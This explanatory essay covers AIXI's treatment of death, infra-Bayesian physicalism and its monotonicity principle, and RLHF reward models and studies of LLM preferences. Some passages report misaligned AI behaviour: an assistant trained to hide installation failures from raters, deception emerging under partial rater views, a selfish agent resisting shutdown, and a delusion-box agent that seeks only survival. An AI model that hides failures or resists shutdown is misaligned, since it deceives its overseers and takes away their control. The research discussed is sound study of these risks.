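People write wills, plant trees they won't see grow and sometimes die to save others, even though no agent recovers from its own death. Kosoy considers a robot bodyguard whose goal is to keep someone alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. It should do so if this gives the person time to escape.

Instrumental rewards can't represent this goal properly. The simplest way to include death is to add an observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies. All deaths are then the same instrumental state, so they all get the same reward. Suppose each step is worth 1 while the person is alive, 0 once the person is dead, and 0.5 if the robot is dead. The robot will block the bullets, because 0.5 is better than 0. But it will also throw itself in front of bullets that it knows will pass through it and kill the person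 anyway. If the robot's death is worth 0 instead, it has no reason to block the bullets in either case.

Kosoy discusses three other ways to handle death:

- The agent could imagine itself as a ghost that keeps watching the room but can't act. Different deaths would then lead to different observations. Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.
- The designer could allow many "dead" states that look the same to the agent but have different rewards. The robot would then sacrifice itself for the right reasons. As with the undetectable creature, however, this gives up the guarantee of learning.
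- The agent could sometimes let an adviser choose its actions, and learn from the adviser's choices which irreversible acts are worthwhile. Kosoy expects that one could prove a learning guarantee for this method, but hasn't done so.

Kosoy speculates that the last method may also describe people, who could learn from their society when a sacrifice is worth making. It wouldn't explain why the whole of humanity would sacrifice itself, since nobody would be left to give the advice, but she thinks this fits our intuitions.

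AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of these programs stop producing percepts. No algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI has to include them, and the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that AIXI behaves exactly as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI therefore gives dying the same value whether its friends prosper or starve afterwards.

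This zero has a strange effect on the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that has a 50% chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives 2. The first reward has a weight of ½, the second ¼, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth only 2/3, because each risky choice halves the chance of receiving that reward and every later one.

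Now subtract 3 from both rewards, so that the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. In ordinary reinforcement learning with an endless future, subtracting the same amount from every reward changes nothing. Here it reverses the agent's preference:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, worth 0 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
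| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

Subtracting 3 from the rewards makes life worse than death, because death's reward stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when its rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that such a system could itself be dangerous.

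The last two rows follow a different interpretation by Wyeth and Hutter, in which the missing probability means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next. Their agent assumes the worst possible rewards from then on. The risky action is better on both scales, since even the worst future gives the same reward as playing safe. Changing the scale no longer affects the agent's choice, but the agent no longer recognises death.

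AIXI also can't learn from experience how likely it is to die. Suppose one hypothesis gives it a 10% chance of dying at every step and another makes the same predictions without any danger. Each time the agent survives, the dangerous hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one. After 50 steps, its relative weight has fallen to about 0.5% of what it was. The only evidence in its favour would be the agent's death, which the agent can't observe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero as long as it survives, whatever the true risk is. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

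The risk of death gives an agent with a delusion box one reason to pay attention to the world. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box already supplies the highest reward, so the agent can lose reward only by dying. It would protect itself carefully and ignore everyone else, unless they threatened it or could help it survive.

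Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI lets designers assign a utility to a history that ends. A designer could set the utility of the robot bodyguard's final history to the probability that the person survives, based on everything the robot saw before it died. The robot would then block the bullets only when it expected this to save the person. Like a parent who signs a will, it could never find out whether its expectations were right.

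## Can an agent defined without an observer's viewpoint judge a world worse than nothing?

AIXI gives its own death the same value whatever happens to everyone else, because its values can depend only on what it perceives. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory without this limit. It describes the universe from the outside, and its agents can value anything the universe computes, even if they never find out about it. But agents in the original theory cannot judge a world containing nothing but suffering to be worse than no world at all, a judgement most people make easily.

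### Planning for the worst

"Infra-Bayesian" describes how these agents handle uncertainty. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI has a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set *C* of distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected utility across the set:

value of *π* = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the expected utility of *π* under *P*.

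Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, which has no definite probabilities, *Knightian* uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent wins a prize if it names the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. It values a bet on black at 0, because there may be no black balls, and a bet on yellow at 0 for the same reason. But if it tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow, it has a one in three chance of winning whatever the proportions are. It therefore prefers the toss to either bet, which violates independence in the same way as the doctor's toss between two patients.

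The agent uses a set because it is smaller than the world it lives in, so none of its hypotheses can describe the world completely. In the podcast episode *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging the set into one distribution. They discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. One of its hypotheses is right about the even days, but none is right about the odd days. Kosoy explained that a Bayesian agent's errors about the odd days can also stop it from learning the truth about the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd days unspecified. As long as the real environment is in its set, it gets at least the utility it calculated for the worst case.

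### Caring about what the universe computes

The "physicalism" in the name is a response to a problem with agents like AIXI. Suppose somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera. If the agent describes the world in pixels, the hypothesis "when every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics stay the same", so AIXI gives it significant probability. A physicist would dismiss it, because a camera under a towel is a complicated arrangement of particles with no special role in nature.

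A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe without reference to the agent. To predict what it will see, the agent looks for where in that universe its own source code is running and checks what inputs the code receives there. Its goals take the form of a *loss function*, a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower numbers are better. The loss depends only on which computations the universe runs and what they output.

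If a person's mind is a computation, unobserved suffering counts automatically. The program that manages the village's water supply can have a loss that rises with each sick villager, and cutting the phone line does not lower it. Suffering animals in a galaxy whose light will never reach us also count, although Kosoy's earlier experiment-based rewards left them out. The agent can also replace classical physics with quantum theory and keep its goal, because the goal does not refer to atoms.

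However, the agent can't care about what a computation is made of. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run a model of physics that contains many paperclips, so a simulation would do just as well. The agent also can't distinguish a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. The theory therefore can't represent the values of a conservationist who wants a real forest and wouldn't accept a perfect simulation instead.

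### Does a second copy count?

In the theory, it also doesn't matter how many times the universe runs a computation. If two computers run identical simulations of a person in agony, the loss is the same as if only one did.

Kosoy defends ignoring the number of copies by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program. If we move them into the same room, and then replace them with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, it is no longer clear whether there are two copies or one. If the number of copies mattered, we might have to say that a computer with thicker wires contains more suffering.

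This argument shows that the number of copies is sometimes vague, but it doesn't follow that the number never matters. Nobody can say exactly where one hill ends and the next begins, yet Scotland clearly has more hills than the Netherlands. Someone who thinks that torturing two identical people is twice as bad as torturing one can admit that double-checked bytes are a borderline case.

The disagreement makes little difference to ordinary ethics. Two villagers with the same disease have different memories and thoughts, so they are different computations and both count. It matters much more for simulated minds, which are easy to copy exactly, and for a universe so large that it contains duplicates of everybody.

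### Finding out which programs run

To use its loss function, an agent has to know which computations a physical universe runs. It starts with joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and a list *y* that gives an output for every program under consideration. Most such lists contain errors, such as giving 42 instead of 63 as the answer to 7 × 9.

The *bridge transform* adds a set *α* of every list consistent with the physical facts. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Marcus Ogren and Kosoy, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every list in *α* gives 63, the universe runs the computation. If some give 63 and others give 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer. In that case, nobody has ever worked it out, entered it into a calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

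The transform identifies running programs by comparing how the world would look if their outputs were different. Suppose a program's output is 0 or 1. If the physical world would look completely different in the two cases, the universe runs the program. If it would look the same, the program may not be running. In an intermediate case, a faulty screen shows the output 70% of the time and otherwise stays blank. The two cases then look the same 30% of the time, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.3.

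### Why more computation is never worse

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but it can never rule this out. The argument, leaving aside probabilities, goes like this:

1. The transform allows a combination of *y*, *α* and a physical state only if *y* is in *α*. It also requires that replacing *y* with any other list in *α* give a combination of outputs and physics that the agent's original beliefs allow. If physics leaves an output open, the agent's beliefs have to leave it open too.
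2. Take a combination that passes this test, and shrink *α* to a smaller set that still contains *y*. There are now fewer replacements to check, and they have all passed already. The transform therefore allows the new combination as well.
3. A smaller *α* means that physics settles more outputs, so more programs are running. Whatever the agent believes, it must therefore allow for universes that run more programs, including one that runs them all.
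4. The agent judges its options by the worst case. If running an extra program would raise the loss, the worst case is that the program is already running.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent therefore acts as if it had a different loss function. This function gives each universe the highest loss of any universe that runs at least the same programs, with the same outputs. Suppose an empty universe has a loss of 5, a happy life lowers the loss by 5 and a life of torture raises it by 10:

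| Programs the universe runs | Original loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 15 |
| The happy life | 0 | 10 |
| The life of torture | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Torture alone is much worse than nothing under the original loss function, but the two are equally bad under the loss function the agent acts on. With that second function, adding torture to a happy world also makes no difference. The agent still wants to create a happy life, because in the worst case that life isn't running yet.

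This result is called the monotonicity principle: a universe that runs more computations is never worse. (It is unrelated to statewise dominance, which some authors also call monotonicity.) Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about the experience of being in a red room and the experience of being in a green room. The universe may run the agent in either room, in both or in neither. Its losses must satisfy

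*L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red) ≥ *L*(both)

*L*(neither) ≥ *L*(green) ≥ *L*(both).

The agent can prefer the green room to the red one, but however much it hates red, it can't prefer being only in the green room to being in both.

Kosoy told Filan that the principle comes from the possibility of describing the universe in more detail, moving from tennis balls to bacteria, atoms and quantum fields. Beneath the quantum fields there may be something smaller, which could be running computations full of suffering people. Kosoy and Appel wanted a more detailed description to rule out possibilities and never add any. The agent therefore has to allow from the start for the possibility that those people exist.

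### Worse than death

If more computation is never worse, then the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and creating another universe that never interacts with ours can't be bad, even if everyone in it suffers.

For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death. Kosoy and Appel define its loss using every life history that some copy of the agent lives through. If a history stops early, they assume the worst way it could have continued. The agent's loss is the loss of its best-off copy. Suppose the loss of a complete life can range from 0 to 100, and a patient faces a painful illness that would bring hers to 90. If she dies now, the worst continuation could bring the loss to 100, so she must choose the illness. The theory therefore excludes the values of anyone who would refuse treatment to avoid months of agony. It also allows a selfish agent to create ten copies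 of itself and torture them, as long as another copy is doing well.

Kosoy and Appel point out that a selfish agent of this kind would resist being shut down, but they argue that an AI system that learned a person's values and then applied the monotonicity principle might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly if its only options were destroying everything and a future even worse than that, but something would already have gone badly wrong by then. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. An AI would have a reason if it tried to satisfy several people by building a world for each. Alice's world might then contain what Bob considers atrocities, and the AI would underestimate how much he minded.

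Kosoy also points out that a finite universe can run only so many computations, so a computer that simulates torture can't simulate something better at the same time. An agent that values happiness would therefore rather use computers to simulate happiness than torture, but this gives it no reason to prefer an empty universe to torture. It also gives no protection against suffering that is a by-product of something the agent wants.

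### An ice cream for a century of torture

A critic of infra-Bayesianism argues that the problem doesn't depend on physicalism. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information about, such as the insides of quarks. For all it knows, quarks contain an enormous number of people who are already suffering exactly this torture.

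The argument also assumes that the badness of identical copies grows more slowly than their number. Suppose *n* copies are √*n* times as bad as one. If there are already 10²⁰ copies, one more adds only about a 20-billionth as much badness as the first. In the worst case, no hidden children are enjoying the same ice cream, so it keeps its full value and the agent accepts the offer.

An ordinary Bayesian can share this view of copies and still refuse. She has no reason to think there are more hidden copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so any discount for copies applies to both. The infra-Bayesian agent goes wrong because it assumes only bad things are hidden.

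If every copy counted fully, one more victim would always add the same amount of badness, and this argument would fail. But infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't count copies at all, so it would need major changes to count them this way.

Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesianism leads to this result only if the agent's set of distributions allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. An agent whose hypotheses rule out people inside quarks would refuse the offer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows such simulations because this makes its hypotheses behave well when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

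The reply seems correct but incomplete. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assume the worst about what it has evidence about. If it sees an unbroken chair, it can infer that something is keeping the chair intact, and it has no reason to break the chair. But the reply makes the agent's concern for a torture victim depend on how confidently the agent can rule out hidden copies of him, while most people would refuse the offer without having any view about quarks.

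One reader suggested changing the worst case instead. Expecting surprises to do harm makes sense in a city, where almost any random change makes things worse, but less sense in a minefield, where a random explosion might clear some of the mines. The reader proposed giving a completely random world a utility of 0 and assuming that surprises push utility towards 0 from either side. A plan to create a hell would then be as fragile as a plan to create a paradise. The reader didn't work out how this would affect the theory's proofs.

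### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses in 2021, roughly from the most to the least plausible:

- Humans aren't physicalist agents. Evolution had no need to make us see ourselves as just another part of the universe, and it took us centuries to stop treating human minds as special. A model of human values would then need a theory of observers who live in a physical universe but give themselves a special place in it.
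- The theory is wrong. They saw an easy way to remove the monotonicity principle, but expected that it would damage the agent's ability to learn.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. An agent that gives some probability to an afterlife will rank death above the worst possible life.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its strange consequences.

Belief in an afterlife can explain a preference for death only in people who hold that belief. Many people would choose death over endless torture because they expect nothing afterwards.

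Accepting the principle would mean telling these people that their preference is a mistake. Kosoy has speculated that we may be confused about hell, and that people there might have no conscious experience. Without independent evidence for this, the intuition that hell is worse than nothing seems more secure than the theory that conflicts with it.

Kosoy later developed the idea that humans aren't physicalists. She describes a *transcartesian* agent, an AI system that treats its user, but not itself, as a special observer. Its loss can depend on the user's actions and observations, and this part doesn't have to obey the monotonicity principle, so it can represent a user's preference for death over agony. But each hypothesis now needs rules that connect the physical world to what the user sees, which brings back some of the problems that physicalism was meant to solve. For example, the AI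 might come to believe that the user lives in a simulation. Kosoy doesn't think this would put the AI at odds with its user, because the user would find the same evidence convincing.

### A more conservative transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* returns to the easy fix and makes it work better than Kosoy and Appel expected. It calls the original bridge transform *liberal* and replaces it with a *conservative* one:

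1. Apply the liberal transform to the agent's beliefs.
2. Keep only the maximal elements, in which *α* can't be any larger. These are the possibilities in which the universe runs no more programs than it has to.
3. Wherever *α* leaves an output open, add the versions with each of the other outputs.
4. Close the set by adding all mixtures and limits of its members, and every version with lower probabilities.

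Kosoy describes the resulting agent as one that assumes a program isn't running unless the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must be. The second step rules out unseen torture in an apparently empty universe. The worst case for that universe is then a loss of 5 instead of 15, so the agent can prefer it to a universe that runs only the life of torture. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

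The third step is needed because the theory doesn't let an agent be certain of a program's output unless the program runs. If *α* contains the outputs 1, 2 and 3, the agent's beliefs must allow each of them to be correct. Ogren and Kosoy call a set of beliefs a *computationalist hypothesis* if it meets this requirement and the correct list is always among those that *α* leaves open. They prove that the conservative transform always produces such a hypothesis and can produce every one of them. Applying the transform again changes nothing. They also prove that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist.

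### When learning more adds possibilities

The conservative transform lacks one useful property of the liberal one. Ogren and Kosoy show this with a universe that has only one possible physical state and a choice of two lists of outputs, which we can think of as a single program whose output is 1 or 2. They compare an agent that has no idea what the output is with one that is certain it is 1:

| Agent's belief | Possibilities under the liberal transform | Possibilities under the conservative transform |
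|---|---|---|
| The output is 1 or 2 | Running with output 1; running with output 2; not running | Not running |
| The output is 1 | Running with output 1 | Running with output 1 |

Being certain that a program outputs 1 is a narrower belief than thinking it could output 1 or 2. Under the liberal transform, narrowing the belief only removes possibilities. Under the conservative transform, it adds the possibility that the program is running with output 1, which the uncertain agent had ruled out. The uncertain agent was confident that the program had no connection to the physical world, although it knew nothing about the program or the world.

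Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Its worst-case loss is 0 while it is uncertain and 10 once it knows the output, even though it had considered that output possible. Under an infra-Bayesian guarantee, an agent does at least as well as its worst case if the truth lies within its beliefs. Here the truth lies within its beliefs, but the agent does worse. This is presumably the kind of damage to learning that Kosoy and Appel feared.

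A more detailed description can have the same effect. If an agent describes a computer only as a warm box, the box looks the same whatever the program outputs, and the agent concludes that the program isn't running. If it describes the circuits, it finds that the program is running. An agent that hates suffering could therefore be confident that a data centre contains no suffering because it hasn't modelled the chips.

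Because being certain of a program's output counts as running it, an agent that wants to prevent a kind of suffering also has a reason not to simulate it in detail. It can still use rules of thumb to conclude that a life would be terrible. Ogren and Kosoy regard this caution about simulation as an advantage, because an AI system should not torture simulated people to find out how they would react. They note that it could also make learning harder, and suggest that the agent might have to ignore what happens on one trusted computer.

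### What the agent can learn

Neither version of the theory has a proof that its agents can learn. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel hadn't proved this, but thought they could prove a simple result: if an experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in without any loss, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes learning as the biggest gap in the theory. The theory still needs a definition of regret for physicalist agents and proofs that they can keep it low. Several proofs in Kosoy's work on quantum mechanics also rely on the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to check which of them hold without it.

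Kosoy, who now calls the framework *formal computational realism*, thinks the principle still reflects a real limit. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. The conservative transform lets the agent care about hidden torture, but its belief that there is none rests on an assumption rather than evidence. People make much the same kind of assumption when they suppose that no one is suffering inside a quark.

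Kosoy has also proposed a definition of learning for these agents. In general, they can't learn about the physical universe by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. Instead, the agent first runs computations in a simulator to learn about mathematics, including how its possible plans would turn out. It then writes a program to control its behaviour in the real world. Learning this way requires unlimited experiments, so the definition ignores the side effects of running them, including any suffering in the simulations. Any proof that an agent can learn in this sense would therefore cover only agents judged as if suffering in their experiments didn't count.

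## Do language models trained on human preferences inherit these limits?

Nobody has built AIXI or a physicalist agent, but developers routinely train chatbots on human preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers written by a language model. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A reward model is a utility function over answers, so it can't represent preferences that fit no utility function. The language model may or may not end up with the same limits.

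### From choices to numbers

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, a rater picks the first with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log *P* over those choices, where *P* is the predicted probability of each one. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model is often a language model with an extra output, which usually produces a single number at the end of the answer.

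Giving each answer a single number implies that preferences are complete and transitive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that raters can't declare a tie, and that an answer keeps the same reward whatever the alternatives were. Such a reward can't represent the preference of the guest who won't take the last mango. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the formula as a local approximation that doesn't claim human values are literally a single number, but the next stage of training maximises that number as if they were.

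### A rater who can't compare two answers

Priya is comparing two answers to a patient's question about a serious diagnosis, one candid and one comforting. She judges both by honesty and kindness, and like Nadia with her two careers, she has no fixed rate for trading one value against the other. She still has to pick one answer on the rating form.

Benavoli and colleagues model such a rater as putting a weight *w* on one value and 1 − *w* on the other, where *w* varies from one choice to the next. Suppose Priya's weight on honesty averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The candid answer scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the comforting one scores 4 and 7. Correcting a typo in the candid answer raises both its scores by 0.1. If she sees each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards make these predictions:

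| Comparison | How often Priya picks the first | Prediction of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Candid or comforting | 50% | 33% |
| Corrected candid or comforting | 55% | 72% |
| Corrected candid or original candid | 100% | 83% |

The reward model would represent her as indifferent if it had only the first row, but with all three it represents her as erratic, because no set of rewards fits her choices. It ranks the comforting answer clearly above the original candid one and clearly below the corrected one, so correcting a typo is enough to make it favor honesty over kindness.

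Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational rater of this kind looks like someone who makes random errors, and that these apparent errors are largest where her values conflict most. If an assistant has no uncertainty about her utility function, leaving a decision to her is then never optimal, because the assistant treats her reversals as mistakes. They propose letting raters mark two options as incomparable, and learning several utility functions instead of one. In a simulation with two hidden utility functions, their method recovered both from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes that don't affect the choices.

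### What raters can't see

Other raters have firm preferences about what happened but see only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does in that case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total reward she expects. If the training process treats her choices as if she had seen everything, it learns how good events *look* to her and favours the policy that looks best.

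In their example, an assistant installs two pieces of software. The first installation succeeds, which is worth 1, and the second fails, which is worth −5. A rater who sees the error message scores the session at −4. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a trusting rater sees only the success and scores the session at 1. Training therefore rewards the assistant for hiding the failure, much as a reward based on phone calls favoured cutting the village's phone line.

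Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, a policy that is best by this measure but not truly best must exaggerate its results more than the truly best policy would, give up true reward to make a good impression, or do both. If the designers know what the rater believes, they can sometimes infer the true rewards from her choices. In other cases, several reward functions fit her choices, no matter how many she makes.

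The proof concerns idealised raters, but Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when raters saw only part of the work or had little time. Raters can also be inconsistent when they see everything they are rating. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The average ratings differed by about 18 points out of 100, though the survey used only two pairs of prompts.

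### Many raters, one reward

Developers usually pool many people's choices between answers without recording what each person values. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard training then follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives.

Suppose three of five raters prefer a brief answer to any long one, and the other two prefer any long answer to the brief one. If they compare the brief answer with one long answer, the brief one wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Now suppose they also compare both with a padded version of the long answer, which all five consider worse than the original. The brief answer still wins 60% of its comparisons. But the original long answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the padded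 one, an average of 70%, so it now gets the highest reward even though no rater has changed their opinion of the first two answers.

Raters can exploit this rule, as the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* explains. If the three who like brevity falsely say they prefer the padded answer to the original long one, the original's average falls to 40% and the brief answer wins again.

Counting wins can also hide how much people care. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer *A* by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer answer *B* by 10. If everybody always picks their favourite, *A* wins, although *B* gives a much higher average utility. But if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60% pick *A* only 73% of the time, while the others almost never do. *A* then wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks *B* first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility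 is lost by pooling preferences, and finds much better guarantees when choices vary randomly than under the usual assumption that people always pick their favourite.

Pairwise data from anonymous raters cannot reveal which groups they belong to, however much is collected. If half the raters rank three answers *A*, *B*, *C* and half rank them *C*, *B*, *A*, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them *B*, *A*, *C* and half rank them *C*, *A*, *B*. But *A* is the favourite of half the raters in the first case and of none in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that binary comparisons aren't enough. Their criticism also covers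 newer methods that train the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

### Do the trained models have utility functions?

A language model doesn't have to share the structure of the reward model used to train it. The reward model scores finished answers, and one of the best answers to Priya's patient might be to ask how much she wants to know. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values, which they tested directly.

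Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed replies. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a utility function with random variation, similar to the Bradley-Terry model. The function fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, and these models named their highest-utility option in open-ended questions more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lotteries values closer to their expected utility.

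In one test, GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. Its answers followed a hyperbolic curve like Omar's, which doesn't fit the standard theory and leads to broken plans.

The forced choice weakens the evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a gap in its preferences. They inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparison with GPT-4o using two response scales. The model again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

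That answer could mean indifference or incomparability, and adding one more life to one side would help tell them apart. Few tests allow for this difference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" but leaves both answers out of its rankings, while *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts "incomparable" as a failure of rationality.

Later studies disagree about how coherent the choices are:

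| Study | Models and choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Seven models; lives saved in different groups, and policies | One utility function per model and topic predicted 94.4% of new choices |
| Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | Seven open-weight models; moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and atomic half-lives | One ranking with random errors almost never explained the choices, and a mixture of rankings often did better |
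| Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Five models without reasoning; pairs of moral violations | One ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices, and a mixture fitted 13 |

Differences in the choices tested may explain part of the disagreement. Many of Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes differ in the number of lives saved, which gives a model an easy way to rank them. Chawla and colleagues used harder dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

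They suggest that a model contains several coherent points of view, learned from many authors and raters. Their results for factual questions make this less convincing. For two of the models, it took a mixture of more than four rankings to explain the answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, and people's conflicting values can't account for that.

Averaging can also make inconsistent choices look coherent. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options changed either a model's ranking or where its choices were inconsistent in 26 of 30 cases. But when they averaged each model's choices over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, and these four rankings were nearly identical. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so some of the coherence they found may come from averaging. However,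 Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's answer before it could reason, and a model that reasons first may be more consistent.

Even a coherent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since adding a plea for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%. So the fitted utilities describe how a model answers questions about outcomes, but they didn't act as goals in these tasks.

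Language models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked language models' estimates of these amounts and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. An assistant that relies on such estimates can therefore misrepresent a user whose own preferences are consistent.

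### Better models of preference, or something else?

Some researchers want to keep preferences but stop reducing each answer to a single score. A model that looks at two answers together and predicts the winner can represent cycles, in which raters prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) objects that ranking 100 answers this way takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores. It also points out that systems with separate scores for different qualities usually combine them at the end, which restores transitivity. Another approach treats training as a game in which a policy wins when raters prefer its answer to a rival's. If the three preferences in a cycle are equally strong, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

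Mazeika and colleagues propose keeping utility functions but changing whose preferences the functions represent. They retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data. But the method still assumes that the assembly's values fit one utility function.

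Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a record of choices leaves those reasons out. They would reserve reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one good for another. In other settings, an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and the people it affects would negotiate those norms. A norm for medical advice might require the system to tell the truth but let the patient decide how much to hear, so nobody would need to assign a weight to honesty.

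Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) support the diagnosis in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values, using preferences as a stand-in instead. They recommend drawing on anthropology and philosophy, where scholars describe values together with the customs and purposes that give them meaning.

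Even with norms, somebody has to judge whether an answer follows them, so the problem of measurement remains. If raters do this by picking the better of two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumptions apply again. Raters could instead mark each answer as acceptable or not. Priya could then accept both the candid answer and the comforting one without ranking them, but the record would no longer show that she prefers the version without the typo.
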